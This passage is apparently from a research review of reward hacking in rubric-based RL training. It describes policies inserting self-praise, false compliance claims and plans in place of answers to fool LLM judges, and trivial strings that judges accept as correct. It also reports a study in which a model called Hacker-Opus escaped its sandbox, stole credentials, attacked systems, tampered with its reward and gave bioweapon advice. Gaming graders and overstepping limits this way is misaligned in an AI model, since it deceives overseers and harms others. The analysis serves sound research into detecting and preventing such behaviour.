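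Once hacking began, the feature spread quickly in every run except the one for format, where the policy seems to have had trouble producing the structure. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for specific words, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

A smaller bonus delayed hacking without preventing it. On health conversations, hacking with specific words began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. On instructions, format hacking began at steps 316 and 262 with the same two bonuses. It then took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers at each of the three bonus sizes tested. All these bonuses are much larger than the 0.08 that the disclaimer adds in the fever rubric, so a minor criterion might take far longer to lead to hacking.

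### What the bonus cost

Wang and colleagues tested the models that had learned to hack on IFBench or HealthBench, depending on which prompts they had trained on.

| Training reward | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| With bonus for tone | – | 43.2 |
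| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On instruction following, all three bonuses left the model worse than before training. On health conversations, the models trained with bonuses for words and tone still improved slightly, but less than the model trained on the clean score. The self-praise bonus did the most damage on both tasks, although hacking began latest with that bonus. It may have lowered the IFBench score partly because a sentence of self-praise at the end can break a length limit or a rule about the closing words. The HealthBench score is harder to explain this way.

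The clean score is itself a judge's opinion, though it was close to human opinion where the researchers checked. Two of them marked answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The larger uncertainty is that all these results come from one small model. (The paper also uses the runs to test an agent that detects hacking from training logs.)

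A test can miss the damage if its judge favors the rewarded feature. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the model trained on the clean score got 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favors some of the hacking patterns.

### Whether the habit spreads

Some of the bonuses also lowered scores on WritingBench, which tests a kind of task the models hadn't trained on. Among the models trained on instructions, the one rewarded with the clean score got 4.4, and the three rewarded with a bonus got between 3.9 and 4.0. Among the health models, the bonus for self-praise lowered the score from 4.1 to 3.3, while the other bonuses made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues don't report whether these models used the rewarded words or self-praise in their writing, so the lower scores could also come from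 a more general loss of skill.

More worryingly, a model rewarded for cheating on one task might become willing to misbehave in other ways. There is evidence of this from outside rubric training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise a 2025 Anthropic study in which models discovered reward hacks while training on coding tasks and then behaved badly in unrelated situations.

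*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2026) reported a larger test. The researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model about the size of Claude Opus, on 80 environments they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if a company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model went well beyond the shortcuts it had learned in training. In simulated tests of hacking skills, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the training is a likely cause.

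But the model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no high reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the current task. They interpret it as trying to get a high score on whatever task it is doing. This is less alarming than general misbehaviour, but it is also hard to detect, because the usual tests of a model's conduct showed little wrong.

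It is unclear how much of this applies to surface-feature checks. Hacker-Opus learned from many kinds of vulnerable environments, and its written reasoning during the attacks expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. A policy can learn to add a disclaimer or repeat a keyword without reasoning about the grader at all. Neither CHERRL nor the experiments with instruction checks tested whether such a policy would later do anything worse.

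## When the judge credits a criterion that is not met

A judge model sometimes passes a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Deciding whether a few sentences really explain why a fever is serious, for example, is harder than checking whether a disclaimer phrase is present, which a program can do without error. When the judge wrongly passes a criterion, the answer earns the full points for it, and nothing later in the training step corrects the mistake.

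In the earlier group of four answers, none recommends taking the baby to a doctor. Suppose the answer that explains the fever and mentions fluids also includes "you could mention it to your doctor at the next visit", and a lenient judge accepts this as urgent medical assessment (A, ten points). The answer's reward rises from 0.36 to 0.76 and its advantage from +0.12 to +1.29, the highest in the group. The answers differ on A only because of the judge's mistake, so training reinforces the vague sentence.

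Judges tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of text. A policy that writes many answers to thousands of prompts will eventually produce wording that they wrongly accept, and training will reinforce that wording. Random mistakes would mostly slow training down, because they wouldn't favor any particular wording.

False credit also matters more when few answers meet a criterion. Suppose 20 answers out of 1,000 recommend urgent assessment, and the judge passes those 20 and another 100 that don't. The judge is wrong about only 10% of the answers, but five out of six of the answers it passes don't meet the criterion.

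### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much false credit a policy receives during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 scientific ones, with rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each field they trained twice with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. The reference judge was a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which graded the policy's answers by the same rubrics. The panel's grades were never used in the training reward.

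To choose the two training judges, the researchers had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. The table compares the models' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts. "False credit" is the share of all verdicts in which the model credited a criterion that the panel's majority judged unmet.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False credit, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, science |
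|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Even at 83% agreement, a large share of a judge's credits can be wrong when few criteria are met. The untrained policy met few of the medical criteria, earning only about a quarter of the available points from the panel. If it also met about a quarter of the criteria, roughly a third of the credits that GPT-4o-mini awarded before training were wrong.

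### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy learns is false credit. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test prompts, and they picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

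$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint $t$, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

Suppose at step 100 the judge credits the answer to the worried parent with B and C. At step 125 it also credits urgent assessment (A, ten points), warning signs (D, four points) and the disclaimer (E, two points). The panel accepts D and E, but all three members reject A because the answer only suggests mentioning the fever to a doctor. Ten of the 16 newly credited points were therefore rejected, so the exploitation rate for this prompt is 62.5%. If one panel member had accepted A, the rate would be zero.

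With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these policies received higher scores from the panel.

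The 65% is the false share of new credits, not of all the policy's credits. Once a policy reliably meets a criterion, it no longer produces new credits, so the new credits come increasingly from borderline cases. This alone could raise the rate, but the same thing should happen under the strong judge, where the rate didn't rise. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the overclaim fraction, which counts every criterion that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

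Training with the weak judge still helped for a while. In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no sign that training should stop, though the policy's log-probabilities did.

Scores on HealthBench followed a similar course. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the researchers put the loss at a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but the weak judge stopped helping at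 the same point whether measured by the panel or by HealthBench.

### Checking the panel against experts

The exploitation rate is accurate only if the panel is right, and its members are also language models, which may share blind spots with one another or with the training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared their judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 if two markers always agree.

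| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The panel agrees with the experts about as well as human markers agree with each other on comparable rubrics. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, does just as well as the panel that overrules it. Some of the new credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement about how strictly to read a criterion.

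Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound, because a credit counts as false only if all three panel models reject it. That is reasonable if the models make independent mistakes, but if they all tend to apply the criteria too strictly, the rates could also be too high. Unanimous rejection, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, matched the experts' verdicts about as well as a single panel model did, so requiring unanimity doesn't seem to remove many of the panel's errors.

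The experts also marked answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. Answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge may be harder to mark correctly, for both the panel and the training judge. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is still hard to dismiss as a quirk of the panel, because HealthBench uses different rubrics and a different grader.

### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three kinds. The table illustrates each kind with the feverish baby example.

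| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a compound criterion that is only partly met | 36.0% | Says the baby needs urgent assessment and explains why | "Take her to hospital now", with no reason |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says the baby needs urgent assessment | "Fever at this age can mean a serious infection" |
| Matching at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | Lists fewer wet nappies as a warning sign | "Watch for any changes in your baby" |

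Most mistakes with compound criteria occurred when the criterion required two parts and the answer had only one. These made up 32.9% of all false credits, while accepting too short a list made up only about 3%. When the judge credited implied content, the answer either never made the required claim or made it without the reason or qualification the criterion asked for. The mistakes about detail came mainly from judges that checked only whether the answer was on the right topic (21.1% of all cases). Less often, the judge accepted a related but different concept, such as a routine check-up in place of urgent assessment.

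The three kinds overlap. An answer that gives the right advice without the required reason could count as a partly met compound criterion or as a missing explanation, so the exact shares depend on how the sorting model classified such answers.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind hardly changed between the two judges, between medicine and science, or over the course of training. The researchers conclude that these mistakes reflect basic limitations of marking by rubric more than the weaknesses of one model. The policy seems to have written more and more on-topic text that nearly met the criteria, which the judges marked leniently. The stable proportions also suggest that it found no special trick for earning false credits.

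### Text written for the judge

Some policies learn to claim in their answers that they have met the criteria. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. An answer earned 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards. The CHERRL experiments deliberately included a bonus for self-praise, but here the policy learned it from an ordinary rubric reward.

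In one example, the user wants an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party and asks for only five exclamation marks. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge repeatedly wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks and announced a correction. A policy trained with a judge that He and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts wrote one clean invitation, which is clearly better to read but contains nine exclamation marks.

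In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on *RubricHub*'s science prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One prompt asks for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. In response, one policy wrote that it had derived the result, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks, although the derivation was missing. Another policy, which did supply formulas, scored 0.648.

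By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers. The researchers had the same judge mark these answers again, with instructions not to reward claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In the first marking, all eight answers had received full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from in those groups.

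The search flagged only 1.7% of the other policy's answers. Before reinforcement learning, both policies were trained with help from a larger model that could see the rubric. The policy that later claimed compliance learned to imitate complete answers that the larger model wrote when instructed to maximise the rubric score. The other policy wrote its own answers and learned which next words the larger model assigned high probability. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the imitated answers claimed compliance, and that reinforcement learning then made such claims more common because the judge accepted them.

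Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run, the policy learned to write a plan for an answer instead of the answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to discuss the effects on performance, provide a quantitative example and give a clear final answer. It did none of this itself, but the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, stricter marking lowered this policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Such a plan contains most of the right terms, so a judge that checks only the topic will pass it.

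### Strings that pass as correct answers

A judge can credit a response that doesn't even contain a plan for solving the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, kept marking these as correct.

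Zhao and colleagues gave judges a question, a reference answer and, as the response, one of ten strings that don't answer the question. The judges decided whether the response matched the reference, without using a rubric. The table shows how often several judges accepted two of the strings for a set of questions on many subjects.

| Judge | A single space | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 76.8% | 73.0% |
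| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 49.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one, so a bigger judge from the same family can be worse. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet rarely accepted the strings on these questions, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on a second dataset. All these models are now old, and a judge that has to check thirty criteria seems less likely to pass a blank space on all of them. The study is better evidence that a judge can accept text no human marker would than of how often rubric judges fail today.

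Asking the judges to reason before deciding, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. A judge with a reference answer can work without the question, but a rubric judge often needs it to decide whether advice is relevant or suits the user.

Training the judge on examples worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They trained two new judges on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The judge with 7 billion parameters accepted almost none of the test strings, which had not appeared in its training data. It also agreed well with human markers on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.90), so it hadn't just learned to reject more answers.

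### Stronger judges and their cost

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced false credit more than any other change that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, but didn't eliminate it. The replacement also didn't make the policy's answers better overall, since the panel still preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without a rubric.

A strong judge is expensive because training requires so many verdicts. With 12,519 medical prompts, 16 answers to each and five passes through the data, the judge grades about a million answers against complete rubrics. Training with the three-model panel as the judge would take about three million gradings. Mahmoud and colleagues say that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

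Price and size are only rough guides to a judge's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B is a sixth of the size of GPT-OSS-120B but agreed with the panel almost as often. It would be an obvious candidate for cheaper training, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but did far worse, and about a third of its verdicts credited a criterion that was not met.

A developer can also train a judge for the task. He et al. collected human verdicts, with reasons, on whether answers met each criterion. They first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these, then trained it on about 14,000 further prompts, rewarding each verdict that matched the expert's. Its agreement with humans rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. This training required a great deal of expert marking.

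Any such test also measures agreement at only one point in time. The figures for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B come from answers that the policy wrote before training. As with e-rater, agreement may fall once the writer adapts to the grader. A more useful test would repeat the comparison on answers from later in training, which the exploitation rate uses.

### Splitting compound criteria and asking for quotes

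Over a third of the false credits involved compound criteria, so an obvious remedy is to split them. For example, "recommends urgent assessment and explains why" would become two criteria, one for the recommendation and one for the explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had already instructed their judges to pass a criterion only if every part of it was met, but the judges often did not follow this instruction.

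They didn't test splitting compound criteria, but they did have the judge mark each criterion separately instead of the whole rubric at once. This changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points, which suggests that the number of criteria in front of the judge isn't the main problem. Compound criteria were still left whole, so the result doesn't show whether splitting them would help.

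Splitting a criterion in two also changes the reward. Under a weighted sum, an answer that meets only one part now earns points for it, whereas a correct judge would have given it none under the original criterion. To keep the original meaning, a developer can check the parts separately but award points only if the answer meets both. As with vetoes, though, each extra check gives the judge another chance to reject a good answer.

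Requiring the judge to quote the answer should work best when the error is crediting something the answer only implies. If the answer never says that the baby needs a doctor, the judge has no sentence to quote. The requirement helps less when the judge accepts a vague statement in place of a specific one, because a judge that accepts "watch for any changes" as covering fewer wet nappies can quote those words as evidence. It doesn't help with criteria that require something to be absent, such as a criterion that the answer not recommend aspirin.

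In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the judge's new instructions, which alone lowered the score from 0.830 to 0.422. Adding a check that removed credit when a quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer lowered it to 0.404. The instructions already told the judge to quote evidence, so having to look for it may have made the judge stricter even without the check.

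How the stricter marking treats honest answers is less clear. The policy that rarely claimed compliance fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the researchers had the judge re-mark only flagged answers, and this policy had very few. In their final science test, they had GPT-4o-mini mark every answer under similar instructions. The two kinds of preparation led to much closer scores there, 0.829 and 0.815 for the models with 7 billion parameters, so the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 shouldn't be assumed to be typical of every model or judge. The researchers also didn't use the stricter marking as a training reward. A policy trained that way might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote, for example by repeating the wording of a criterion.

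### Penalising text aimed at the judge

He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. The first is met if the response is clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second if it is complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. The second targets answers that run on until they reach the length limit, like the repeatedly rewritten party invitation.

They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with examples and give no hack rate. In one example, a teacher asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the two criteria added a note after each joke explaining which requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set. The policy trained with them wrote only the five jokes.

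The all-or-nothing reward probably made these criteria more effective. An answer that fails either one gets no reward, so the policy can't benefit from self-praise that the judge detects. In the fever rubric's weighted sum, a two-point criterion against self-praise would do little to discourage it, because a sentence that gets the judge to credit urgent assessment adds ten points.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which gave an average of 53.6 on their benchmark, compared with 58.1 for an all-or-nothing reward. They suggest that the judge's mistakes on individual criteria may add more noise to a partial score. But the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

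Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a more systematic defence. In their early training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into recurring patterns and wrote a separate rubric to detect them, which they used in all later stages of training. Their reward system lets such a rubric act as a veto. They report that sudden jumps in reward had previously made further training useless, and that the new rubric allowed them to train for longer.

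This approach depends on somebody recognising the trick. Self-praise is easy to spot when a person reads the highest-scoring answers. But an answer that tells a parent to mention the fever at the next visit looks much like a good answer, and a defence rubric written from the obvious cases would not catch it.

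## What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad answer a high reward, because the reward depends only on the features that the criteria mention. The fever rubric, for example, penalises aspirin. Its author could add penalties for ibuprofen, honey and cold baths, which are also unsuitable for a ten-week-old, but an answer that recommended leftover antibiotics would still lose no points.

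A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a list of warning signs, while an absence criterion requires the answer to be free of something, such as a dangerous recommendation. Rubric writers can usually list most of the content a good answer needs, but they can't list every way an answer could be false, bloated or misleading. One broad criterion, such as "contains no false medical claims", would cover many of these faults, but the judge would have to check every sentence for truth, whereas it can confirm that an answer mentions fluids by finding a single sentence that does.

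When a rubric's criteria miss most errors, a model can raise its expected score by adding text. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 4 points, for an expected gain of 0.4 points. It also has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous error, which loses 8 points if a criterion covers it. If the criteria cover one such error in ten, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.04 points, a tenth of the expected gain. If they covered every such error, the expected loss would be 0.4 points, equal to the gain.

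### Two models of neglected quality

Economists worked on this problem long before rubric training. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom ask how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is teachers, who might neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if paid by test scores.

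In the simplest case, a worker divides attention between a measured task ($t_1$) and an unmeasured one ($t_2$). The worker earns $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$, and the personal cost depends only on total attention, so the worker maximises

$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Moving a unit of attention from the unmeasured task to the measured one adds $\alpha$ to the worker's pay and requires no extra effort. Any positive bonus therefore reduces $t_2$, the attention given to the unmeasured task, to zero. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly without a bonus, and that a worker on a fixed wage will divide that work as the employer prefers. Under these assumptions, the best bonus is zero if the unmeasured task is essential.

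More generally, the two tasks may affect each other's cost. If subscripts on $C$ denote partial derivatives, the unmeasured task responds to the bonus according to

$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = \frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}$$

The denominator is positive for a strictly convex cost. If more work on one task makes the other harder, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus reduces the unmeasured work. If more work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus increases the unmeasured work.

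Unlike a worker, a policy doesn't get tired, but meeting the rubric's criteria still competes with conciseness because each sentence added to meet a criterion makes the answer longer. It is less clear that meeting the criteria competes with accuracy, since a policy that learns why fever is dangerous at ten weeks may meet more criteria and also make fewer mistakes. Like a willing worker who does good work without extra incentives, the untrained policy already writes fairly short and accurate answers without any reward for doing so, and training can erode that.

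Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a more extreme case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each, but a proxy reward counts only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a constraint limits how much of all of them is possible at once. If optimization continues until the state settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest value.

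To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its maximum while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the limited resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The proxy would then increase, so it can't have been at its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also derive the conditions under which continued optimization makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

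Rubric training meets these assumptions only in part. A weighted sum can't rise above 1, so the pressure disappears once an answer meets every criterion. Training also lasts only a few hundred steps, often with a KL penalty. Qualities that a rubric omits may still help earn points, as accuracy does when a criterion requires a particular fact. So the theorem gives a reason to expect omitted qualities to decline when they compete with rewarded ones, but it doesn't predict by how much.

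### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such a fall in the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, their stronger training judge. Their reference panel of three models compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

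The weaknesses of the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel agreed on a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these (70%), the panel preferred the untrained model without the rubric but the trained model with it.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
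|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Conciseness, which conflicts most directly with coverage, fell more than 60% of the way to the lowest possible rating. The panel members differed on the size of the changes but agreed that completeness improved and that correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined.

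A stronger training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even with the stronger judge, the trained science policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

However, the instructions for the comparison without rubrics favor concise answers. Judges are to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their frequency, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more false claims. A long answer can therefore rate lower than a short one even if its individual claims are just as reliable. These instructions seem reasonable for medical advice, but another sensible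 set might have produced a smaller reversal, and no physician took part in the comparison.

### What the rubrics rewarded

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The table shows how often the answers met each kind, weighted by points.

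| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
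| Makes no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

A few criteria fitted none of these descriptions. Disclaimers improved most, as one would expect if the policy learns the easiest content first. Overall, presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The split is somewhat rough. For example, a criterion that asks for "clear, jargon-free language" counts as a presence criterion, even though it asks the answer to avoid jargon. About half of the weight is on specific facts, so these rubrics do reward accuracy on the facts they list, but they mostly leave the rest of the answer unchecked.

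After training, the average answer was 5,778 characters long, up from 2,086, and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how these changes were correlated within each prompt, using answers from eight points in training. They first subtracted each prompt's average, because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would otherwise hide the relationship.

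| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the fall in factual correctness. Answers that met more presence criteria had more errors, but only because they made more claims. A reader may still be worse off, because an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has no errors 60% of the time, and one with 28 claims has none only 24% of the time.

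Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish a cause. Length, claims and criteria met all tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the others, and subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove this effect of time. A causal test would be to train one policy on presence-heavy rubrics and another on more balanced ones, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

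Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The same policy gained 0.84 in completeness but lost 0.42 in correctness, 1.38 in conciseness and 0.24 in overall quality. The rubric reversed the panel's preference in favour of the trained policy on 33% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain why the rubric-based preference was weaker, but not why the answers themselves declined less, since the policy had never trained on these rubrics. The smaller decline seems more likely to come from the different prompts.

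### Omission or addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes it mainly to adding up the points. When the criteria stayed the same and only the judge's method of combining them changed, the trained policy's appropriateness fell less. Missing criteria can't explain that improvement, because the same criteria were missing in both versions.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that good judging isn't enough, but they can't tell whether the fault lies in the rubric's list of criteria or in the weighted sum. They varied the judge and the subject but trained every policy on a weighted sum, so their results would look much the same in either case.

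The opposing evidence is also limited, because under holistic scoring the judge can penalize rambling even if no criterion mentions it. The method may therefore work partly by filling in what the rubric omits. Grouping the original criteria word for word is a cleaner test because it gives the judge less freedom, and it still recovered part of the loss, though mainly in medicine.

The researchers also report results that support the omission account. Under the original rubrics, recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward. When they added the criterion asking for a direct and relevant answer, the same recommendation lowered the reward by 4.6 points under the ordinary sum. The table shows the smaller medical model's appropriateness after training with and without the added criterion.

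| Reward | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Holistic scoring | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion helped by 6 to 8 points under every rule, and replacing the sum helped by 9 to 11 points with or without the criterion. The missing criterion and the use of a sum therefore don't seem to be rival explanations. With both changes, the policy still scored 10 points below the untrained model's 54.1.

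Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as a dangerous dose of paracetamol. Even a complete rubric would let an answer make up for a serious fault with points from other criteria if the score were a simple sum.

### Criteria against padding, and penalties for length

The obvious response to missing absence criteria is to write more of them. The best available test of this is the added criterion for scope and relevance, which didn't lower coverage. Under the weighted sum, coverage was 33.7 with the criterion and 32.1 without it. But its weight was large, equal to the rubric's total points divided by the number of ProRubric groups, which is between a fifth and a half of all the original points. In the rubric for the car accident, it was worth about 58 points, compared with 10 for listing urgent warning signs. It is also nearly the same as the physicians' criteria in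 the test, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method.

The judge often misapplied this criterion. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 52.0% of a sample of these verdicts unwarranted. Inserting extra terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion therefore discourages padding much more than it protects the important advice. Li and colleagues dropped penalties from *RubricHub* because judges there also had difficulty with negative criteria.

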